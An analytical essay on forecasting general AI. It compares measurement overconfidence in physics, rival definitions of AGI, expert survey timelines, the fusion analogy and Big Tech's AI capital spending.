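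Agreement between experiments can make errors harder to find. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a figure 17 kilometres per second too low. Experimenters are more likely to stop looking for faults and publish when their result matches the accepted value than when it looks odd. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002, a reprint of their study) mentions a quantity that describes how far certain particles violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate ones differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found the reason in the experiments.

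Shlyakhter followed successive measurements of the average lifetime of a free neutron and found that they converged as experiments improved. But relative to the experimenters' own error bars, later results were no closer to the final value than earlier ones, so physicists had not become better at estimating their errors.

He proposed allowing for this by assuming that the true spread of errors is larger than the stated spread by an unknown factor. A parameter, u, governs how large that factor tends to be, and is roughly the ratio of unsuspected errors to errors that researchers allowed for. If errors followed the normal curve with the stated spread, 5% of results would fall more than two standard deviations from the truth. Past measurements in physics fit a u of about 1, which raises that share to about 25%. Projections of population and energy use fit a u of about 3, which raises it to almost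 50%. So official forecasts, at least in these two fields, have been considerably more overconfident than physical measurements.

The same correction makes the Hubble disagreement look less improbable. On the normal curve, a gap of 7.1 standard errors would arise by chance about once in 800 billion tries. On Shlyakhter's curve with u at 1, it would arise about three times in a thousand. Shlyakhter's curve may not fit this case, because the physics data clearly support its shape only up to about four standard deviations, and the Bern group checked its result far more thoroughly than a typical laboratory does. Three in a thousand is still small enough that the gap needs an explanation, but an overlooked error is a much more plausible one than the normal curve suggests.

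### Twenty years of cosmology, checked afterwards

Croft and Dailey did a similar check for cosmology. They collected 637 measurements of twelve quantities from the abstracts of journal papers published between 1990 and 2010. They treated values based mainly on seven years of WMAP data as correct, and calculated how many of its own standard errors each measurement was from the correct value. Before 2000 the average was close to 2 instead of the expected 1, so they concluded that error bars had been about half the size they should have been. In the later years the average fell to about 1. Over the whole period, 19% of the measurements were more than two standard errors out, compared with an expected 5%, and a few were out by eight or ten.

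Their expected value is slightly off, because normally distributed errors average 0.8 standard errors in size. By that standard, the early error bars were too small by a factor of about 2.5, and the later ones were still too small by about a quarter.

For dark energy, by contrast, the error bars were too large. Croft and Dailey found 28 measurements of dark energy's share of the universe, made since 2003 by about eleven groups. With accurate error bars, about nine of the 28 should have been more than one standard error from the right answer, but only two were. The error bars on recent supernova results looked about three times too large. Some researchers may have been too cautious about systematic errors. When Croft and Dailey left out the systematic part of the supernova errors, the average for one of the two most recent periods rose to 0.77, almost exactly what it should be, but the other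 reached only 0.5.

Some of the later papers probably used WMAP results as an input, so their agreement with WMAP isn't much of a test. Researchers may also have unintentionally favoured results close to the expected value. Croft and Dailey can't distinguish between these explanations with so few measurements, but they recommend that cosmologists make more use of blind analysis, in which researchers hide the answer from themselves until they have finished checking their work.

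Science News' *Centuries on, Newton’s gravitational constant still can’t be pinned down* describes how Stephan Schlamminger, a physicist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured the strength of gravity with a deliberate error built into the experiment. The size of the error was sealed in an envelope so that he couldn't steer the result towards the value he expected. This method, called blinding, protects against wishful thinking but not against a fault in the apparatus, and laboratories still disagree about the gravitational constant. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* reports a new value significantly below some earlier ones.

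Another remedy is to use a method that can't share the old ones' faults. Williams (2026) reports in *Astronomers Use a Neutron Star Merger to Measure Cosmic Expansion* that researchers at Swinburne University of Technology and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tried this by combining telescope observations of a neutron star collision with the gravitational waves it produced. Physicists can calculate how strong such waves are at the source, so their strength on arrival gives the distance without a distance ladder.

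### LIGO and the value of knowing the target

The observatory that first detected gravitational waves, LIGO, shows what a good theory can do for a project. Einstein predicted the waves in 1916. They stretch space slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another, and the strain, h, is the resulting change in a length divided by the length itself. For two black holes or neutron stars in orbit around each other, his theory gives a strain, at best, of about

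h = r₁r₂ / (R × d),

where r₁ and r₂ are the radii of black holes with the two objects' masses, R is the distance between the objects and d is their distance from Earth. Two black holes of 30 solar masses each have radii of about 90 kilometres. When they are 350 kilometres apart and 1.3 billion light years away, h is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. That would change the length of a four-kilometre tube by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton.

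The theory also helped expose a mistake. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Theorists calculated that such strong waves would mean our galaxy was losing mass faster than it plausibly could. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and within several years few physicists believed the claim.

In 1972 Rainer Weiss analysed a different design, which uses lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms at right angles. He estimated the size of each disturbance that could hide a signal, such as ground vibrations and the jitter of the laser light. Physicists then knew what they had to reduce and by how much, but detecting a wave still took them 43 years. LIGO observed from 2002 to 2010 without finding one, and its engineers then rebuilt the detectors to be up to ten times as sensitive. The new detectors can detect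 sources up to ten times as far away, in a volume of space up to a thousand times as large. On 14 September 2015, they recorded a wave from two merging black holes, with a peak strain of about 10⁻²¹.

Even here, the engineers didn't know how long they would wait for a signal. They knew how sensitive the rebuilt detectors would be, and they could use the theory to calculate the strength of the waves from a given collision, but not how often collisions happen. In 2010 the LIGO team and its partners estimated that the detectors would find between 0.4 and 400 mergers of neutron stars a year, which meant a wait of anywhere from a day to a couple of years.

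An exact target and a good theory helped both fields find their mistakes. Weber's signals were stronger than the theory allowed, and the two routes to the Hubble constant have to give the same number, so a gap between them shows that something is wrong even when cosmologists don't know what. But neither the target nor the theory kept researchers from making their error bars too small. People who estimate how far off AGI is are prone to the same overconfidence, and AI benchmarks, which often disagree, aren't meant to measure a single quantity. Two estimates can therefore differ by decades without showing that either is mistaken.

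## Is there an agreed picture of what general AI would be?

Researchers have not agreed on what general AI would be. They use at least half a dozen definitions of AGI, and a system can satisfy one and fail another, so two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may both be right by their own definitions. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived or is near comes from people using different definitions without saying so.

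*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of general AI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks range from anything computable to the things people get paid for.

### Definitions based on performance

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose that work done at a computer accounts for 60% of a country's wages but only 40% of its workers. A system that outperforms people at all of this work, and at nothing else, would meet the definition if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. Goldfeder and colleagues add that the economy keeps producing new kinds of work, so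 no test of this definition could ever be complete.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Machines reach HLMI when they can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much more demanding than doing most tasks, and it includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. A machine that did everything better than people but cost ten times a person's wage wouldn't qualify.

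Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as general but only "emerging", the lowest level.

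*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for the competent level, which it describes as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The two versions of "competent" differ slightly. The median adult can't program, so a system could beat the median adult at programming and still be far worse than the median programmer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which people, which tasks and what resources. Genewein and colleagues point out that better tools also make people more capable, which raises the human standard, so they compare AI with individual people of today.

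Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results by finding which scores tend to go together. From it they take ten broad abilities, adapt the tests that psychologists use for people, and give each ability 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

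| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

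The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, so a system with full marks in nine abilities and no memory storage would get 90%. Someone who thinks that is far too high for such a system might multiply the scores instead, which would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. The psychological theory doesn't settle which method is right, because psychologists developed it to describe people, who all have some of each ability.

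*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, credits this one with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that developers can't declare success after excelling at a convenient few. It also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out autonomous action but don't specify whether a system that performs only when prompted would be enough.

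They also leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they say their score doesn't predict how much work AI could automate. Older informal tests often included physical skills. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. A system could score 100% on the ten abilities and still fail this test because it has no hands.

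### Definitions based on learning

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By this definition, a program that learns chess in 50 games is far more intelligent than one that needs 50 million to play equally well.

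The distinction between doing and learning is old. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter ask whether a young child, who can do less than an adult but may learn faster, is as intelligent. They wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine, and they began by defining it informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

To turn this into mathematics, they imagine an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A game of chess is an environment in this sense, with a reward for winning, and so is a guessing game with coins. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it is never more than 1. The agent's intelligence is then

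Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation consistent with what they have seen.

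Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure. If a description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of its past actions and usually repeats whichever earned the most reward would score higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

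Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces a given result, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them apart. Researchers who find a program that produces the result know that K is at most that program's length, but in general they can't rule out a shorter one. They can only approximate Υ, by testing an agent on a sample of environments.

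Even with an exact value of Υ, nobody could work out how far away AGI is, because the formula doesn't specify which value corresponds to human-level intelligence. By contrast, Lawson's formula gives a number for ignition, and Russell and Norvig could look up Kasparov's rating. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat intelligence as a continuum and say they don't need a precise threshold for AGI. That is reasonable for discussing what might come after AGI, but a forecaster needs a threshold.

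Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence had slowed progress in AI, and that a formal definition would let researchers compare approaches and judge how far the field had come. The first claim now looks too strong, since AI has advanced enormously without an agreed definition, but the second still seems right.

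### One system, three verdicts

Imagine an AI system that can do almost any job people do at a computer. It works for days without supervision and outperforms most lawyers, accountants and programmers. But it can't store new memories, so it begins every job with only the knowledge it had when its training ended. To teach it an unfamiliar skill, its developers have to retrain it on 100,000 examples, while a person would need about 30.

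This system is AGI by OpenAI's definition, as long as computer work makes up most economically valuable work. It isn't AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because it can score at most 90%. It does very badly by Chollet's definition, because it learns new skills more than 3,000 times less efficiently than a person.

A second hypothetical system has the mind of a bright sixteen-year-old who has never had a job. It fails OpenAI's test because it does not outperform people at most economically valuable work. It loses some marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test for gaps in its knowledge and mathematics, but it scores above zero in every area. It matches people on Chollet's measure.

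The developers of these two systems would also have different work left to do. The second system mainly needs to be taught, which might take a few weeks. Nobody knows how long it would take to give the first system a memory and make it learn efficiently, but its developers have already finished if their goal is the one in OpenAI's charter. The effort that AGI requires therefore depends on the definition, even when everyone agrees about what a system can do.

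### Is there one thing to define?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the search for a definition is misguided because "general intelligence" is meaningless. He made this case in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which appears in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* Pinker suggests that intelligence is something like the ability to use information to reach a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is clever, for example, depends on whether you want to win or lose and on which league's rules apply. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will bring better and better gadgets instead of one all-purpose mind.

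Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead he gives the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If the brain is a kind of computer, such an AI is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson thinks almost anyone would call it superintelligent, so whether people can build something like it is a question for engineers.

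Pinker answers that Einstein wasn't brilliant at everything. Einstein's remedy for world conflict was a world government, and producing that advice faster wouldn't make it better. Pinker also argues that speed helps little in science, because the number of possible theories is astronomically large and faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Aaronson objects that his imaginary AI already has Einstein's knack for picking out promising theories before it gets the extra speed.

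Aaronson is right that we can recognise some clear cases of general AI without a definition. But a clear case far beyond the human level doesn't help us locate that level or measure the distance to it. Pinker's conclusion also doesn't quite follow. Legg and Hutter's definition uses nearly the same ingredients as his, but they get a single number by averaging over environments. Pinker could fairly reply that somebody had to choose the weights for that average. Some of his evidence is out of date. He thought it significant that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs, but people now use its successors for both.

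Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a different objection. In a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, he argues that people aren't general either. Evolution made us good at the things our survival depended on, and we mistake these abilities for general intelligence because we can't perceive our blind spots. For example, an ordinary computer can beat Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player in history. LeCun and his co-authors conclude that a definition of AGI based on people isn't about generality, and that one based on all possible tasks is unachievable. For the second point they rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem.

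Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right about the brain, because their dispute is largely about the word "general". A machine that matched people across the whole range of human thought would be just as remarkable if we called it something else. The "no free lunch" theorem is also weaker support than it seems, because it applies when every possible problem counts equally, and most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and under that weighting some agents do better than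 others overall. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new target, an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important people can do and also handle tasks people can't do, but "important" is no easier to define than "economically valuable".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that companies may one day build highly capable general systems. But in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that AGI, however people define it, won't mark a sudden change in what AI systems can do or in their effects. If a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments would have no reason to do anything differently.

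For economic effects this is plausible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that American factories took two to four decades after they began adopting electricity to show large gains in productivity. But they also point out that a system can be dangerous, for instance in the hands of hackers, well before companies deploy it widely. That is a reason to watch for particular abilities as they appear, whether or not anyone calls the system AGI.

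From 2019, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI's board to end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. *Why there is no AGI*, an online essay, reports that the companies replaced this clause with a fixed date in 2032 on 27 April 2026. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super-useful term".

### Claims that AGI has arrived

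In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics at the University of California, San Diego argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that today's systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once we make fair comparisons and stop favouring our own species. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees. They also criticise sceptics who respond to each new success by predicting failure at the next step.

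Chen and colleagues have a point about the sceptics, but their argument depends on judging people and machines by behaviour alone. When a person passes an exam, we infer that they can do much else, because we know roughly how abilities go together in people. Language models learned from text that people wrote, but abilities go together differently in the models. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. They could accept all of Chen and colleagues' evidence and still answer no.

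Company leaders have made similar claims on looser grounds. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, and said that her company's model, Claude, codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which reports her remark, notes that many definitions of AGI come from the companies and tend to reflect what their newest models do best.

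Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." *The Bridge to AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that Fridman had defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said yes, then added that many people use such products for a couple of months before interest dies away. Building a company briefly worth that much might meet Fridman's definition, but it would be a poor test of general intelligence.

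Huang and Greg Brockman made their claims after GPT-6 Astra launched in September. Within days, Gary Marcus disputed that the model was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark OpenAI cited among the model's successes, said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI.

Genewein and colleagues' report is recent enough to cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. By the autumn of 2026, then, well-informed people still gave opposite answers about the same models, and more test results were unlikely to resolve their disagreement unless they first agreed on what to test.

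### How the definition moves the date

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labour" by 2116. Full automation of labour was defined as the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

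An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. The researchers' forecasts put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but the questionnaire told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility and not adoption. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review's prose, and the human team checked it. In one place it also gives HLMI the wording of an older survey, which asked only about "most human professions".)

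The wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Before the question about full automation, respondents considered when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find full automation harder to believe than someone who has read the abstract phrase "every task".

AI Impacts deliberately tested another effect of wording. It asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, such as 50%, and asked others for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. These are two ways of asking for the same forecast, but respondents who gave probabilities tended to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years for a single definition.

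The date for HLMI has also changed over time, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and 2042 in a survey published in September 2026. The date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 between the first two of these surveys. The changes in the HLMI date are small compared with the 69 years between the dates for HLMI and full automation.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines two levels of general AI by specific tests. To count as "weakly general", a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions that need common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. To count as "general", a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects, solve programming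 problems, and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car from the instructions.

Such lists make it possible to settle a question. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, the tests have to be narrow enough to check, and a narrow target is easier to reach, so the predicted dates are probably earlier than they would be for AGI in a broader sense. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be unable to run a small business for a month.

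In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition for its expert panel, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050. Someone who gave both answers would see a 40% chance of it happening by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance of it happening by a date some years later.

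| Forecast | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "weakly general": four tests, no robot | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "general": harder tests, with a robot | October 2032 |
| Survey published September 2026 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | every non-physical occupation, at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |
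| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

A harder target doesn't always have a later date. HLMI includes physical work and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes most of it, yet the date for HLMI is earlier. Different people answered the questions, and they seem to disagree about more than definitions.

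### Disagreement that remains when the words are fixed

Some apparent disputes disappear once people say what they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when many people use it and when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

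Other disputes remain. Sarma and colleagues claim in their summary that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They cite no source for this there, but a result they report from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel supports it. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, so there is little room to argue about what the question means. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%, though these figures are presumably the upper and lower quartiles.

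Events can settle a disagreement of this kind. One of the prize problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's AI runs produced a proof about a version of these equations in 2026. If mathematicians check the proof and decide it earns the prize, the experts who gave 30% will know they were too pessimistic. There is no similar way to find out whether Chen and colleagues were right in February.

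Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement about AGI to three questions of fact: whether developers can build it by giving present methods more data and computing power, how fast businesses would adopt it, and how much faster AI would improve once it could do AI research. The last two make little difference to how hard the first AGI is to build, except that AI could help with the last part of the work. The first question matters most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected in early 2026 that AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one or two years, largely by continuing on the present path. LeCun thinks that language models can never reach human-level intelligence because they have no internal model of how the world works and can't plan. Even if the two men agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still disagree about how much of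 the necessary science has been done.

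## Is general AI an engineering problem, like fusion, or is the science missing?

Fusion researchers already have most of the science they need, and their main obstacles are magnets, steel, lasers and money. If AI researchers are in the same position, as Amodei more or less believes, the remaining work may be enormous but they can plan it. If LeCun is right, they still have to make a scientific discovery, which nobody can budget for.

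The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* argued that the science is missing. Its premises were that fusion has known laws, an accepted blueprint and a large budget, and that AGI has none of these. Some of these three premises have held up much better than others.

### The premises in 2026

AI researchers still have nothing like the laws of fusion. Nobody can write an equation for the data and computing power AGI would need, as Lawson did for the conditions fusion needs, so researchers mostly have to rule out bad ideas by trying them.

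The premise about blueprints overstated the agreement in fusion, where experts agree on a blueprint for an experiment but agree less on one for a power plant. When a commenter denied that experts agree on tokamaks as a source of useful energy, the post's author guessed that 99% of people who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could reach a gain above one. That may be true, but a magnetic fusion power plant needs a gain of about 20.

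There is no consensus on whether existing AI designs could produce AGI if scaled up, although the post claimed general agreement that they would fail at any size. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Several people who run the largest AI laboratories disagree.

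The comparison of spending has reversed since the post was written. One commenter objected from the start that the post compared the cost of building ITER with the cost of training a single model, when it should have used everything AI researchers spend on chips over a similar number of years. By 2026 the choice hardly matters. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter. At that rate, they spend ITER's $25 billion cost every eleven days.

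The commenter who compared AGI to a bomb also offered an argument for the other side. Stars have been fusing nuclei for most of the universe's 13.8 billion years, while nobody has observed any intelligence away from the Earth. This might mean that intelligence rarely arises by chance, but it is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to build on purpose. Similarly, fusion in stars depends on their enormous size, which engineers can't reproduce in a reactor.

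The post's argument therefore rests mainly on the missing laws. Whether money can make up for them depends on whether AGI is an engineering problem or a scientific one.

### Surface area and the runway

Even if the American government had spent 40% of the country's income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had an atomic bomb by 1935. Levin and Maas (2020) use this example in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* to explain why money sometimes fails to speed up research. In 1932 nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later, physicists had divided the problem into parts that separate teams could work on, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives.

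Levin and Maas call this a problem's surface area, meaning how easily people can divide the problem up and work on its parts at the same time. For example, a project might need 100 team-years of work that teams can share, plus ten years of ideas that have to come one after another. Ten teams would finish in about 20 years, a hundred in 11, and a thousand in slightly over ten. The first tenfold increase in budget saves nine years, and the second saves less than one. To go faster, the project needs better ideas or a way to pursue them in parallel.

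A field is on the "runway" when researchers have made the key theoretical discoveries and a huge engineering project could finish the job within several years. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, took about three and a half years, and Apollo took eight. Levin and Maas compare what such projects cost per year:

| Project | Approximate cost per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| LIGO | under $33 million | 19 years |
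| Human Genome Project | $400 million | 13 years |
| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | $475 million | 10 years |
| ITER | just under $2 billion | 12 years, as then planned |
| International Space Station | $11–15 billion | 10 years |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, at its peak | $80 billion | 3.5 or 8 years |

The last figure scales the projects' peak spending to a modern economy rather than giving their actual cost. Each took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, a share equal to roughly $80 billion around 2020. Levin and Maas were interested in the gap between this row and the others because they expected governments to spend on AGI as they had on the bomb, once AGI seemed within reach. Each government would reason that if it could sprint to AGI, so could its rivals.

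They thought AGI would most likely become an engineering problem eventually, but that it wasn't one yet. Researchers might still have to discover some basic operations of human thought, and until they did, larger versions of existing systems wouldn't be enough.

But they took seriously the possibility that a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, lacked only size, and that adding parameters, data and computing power would eventually produce AGI, "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and this possibility is still open.

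Researchers might also keep improving their systems without seeing a route to AGI, until an idea that cost little to implement turned existing machines into general intelligence almost overnight. *Foom & Doom 1*, an online essay, defends a similar view. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet, and cites the human brain as proof that such a core exists. If so, there would be few places to put more people to useful work until the very end, and a Manhattan Project for AGI would mostly waste its money.

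Levin and Maas would find this surprising, because the most comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider, all succeeded through large-scale engineering. That is weak evidence, because they chose to compare AI with large engineering projects. Someone who started from a list of great discoveries, such as the structure of DNA, would expect general AI to come from small teams and sudden insights.

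### Six signs of a runway

How would anyone know that the field had reached the runway? Levin and Maas propose six things to look for, and admit that they are rough. Applied to fusion and AI as they stand in late 2026, they come out approximately like this:

| Sign | Fusion | AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can list sub-problems that would together be enough | Yes, for an experimental reactor | Several rival lists |
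| They know how results depend on resources | Fairly well | For predicting text, but not for general ability |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on new ideas | Mostly | Disputed |
| There are several ways round each obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments give quick feedback | Rarely | Usually, for software |
| Insiders act as though success is near | Some do | Many do |

Fusion does better on the first two signs, which concern knowledge, and AI does better on feedback.

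The most serious gap for AI is the lack of the list Levin and Maas want, a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI. Writing one requires a clear idea of what AGI is. Researchers can name many things that current systems do badly, but nobody can show that fixing them all would be enough, or that AGI requires fixing every one.

### What the spending shows

In 2020 Levin and Maas put considerable weight on the sixth sign. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and Microsoft's $1 billion promise to OpenAI was spread over several years. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion each, so anyone with a convincing case for AGI should have been able to find the money. Levin and Maas concluded that nobody had such a case, and that the field probably hadn't reached the runway.

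The same test now gives a very different result. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The American economy has grown to a little over $30 trillion, so a project on the scale of Apollo would now cost about $125 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend nearly six times that. Most of the money isn't for AGI research. It pays for data centres that also run search engines, online shops and other companies' software. But even if only a tenth of it goes towards building more capable AI, that is $73 billion, close to the $80 billion that Levin and Maas wrongly thought was beyond the private sector.

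Their argument doesn't simply work in reverse, though. If nobody will pay for a project, we can infer that people with inside knowledge don't think it is close to succeeding, but companies may pay for reasons other than expecting success soon. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that quarterly sales at Microsoft's cloud computing division grew by 48% in a year, to $33.2 billion. A company with sales like that can justify new data centres without expecting AGI. It might also build them for fear of losing customers to a rival's chatbot.

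Those who expect AGI could be mistaken. From 1983 to 1993, the American military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative to pursue what we would now call AGI. Levin and Maas say DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what AGI required and misjudged how close it was. The four companies know far more about AI than DARPA did, but they watch one another closely, so their decisions shouldn't count as four independent opinions.

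*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial news report, puts their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash from their operations. A year earlier they had spent $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion. Shareholders are getting nervous. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost nearly $500 billion of its market value on one day in October, and the Business Times quotes a fund manager who wonders "how does all this pay off?" He is asking about profit, though, and a fall in share prices doesn't tell us how much science is left to do. Competition could make AGI cheap and unprofitable for the companies that build it, and very useful AI that falls well short of AGI could make them rich.

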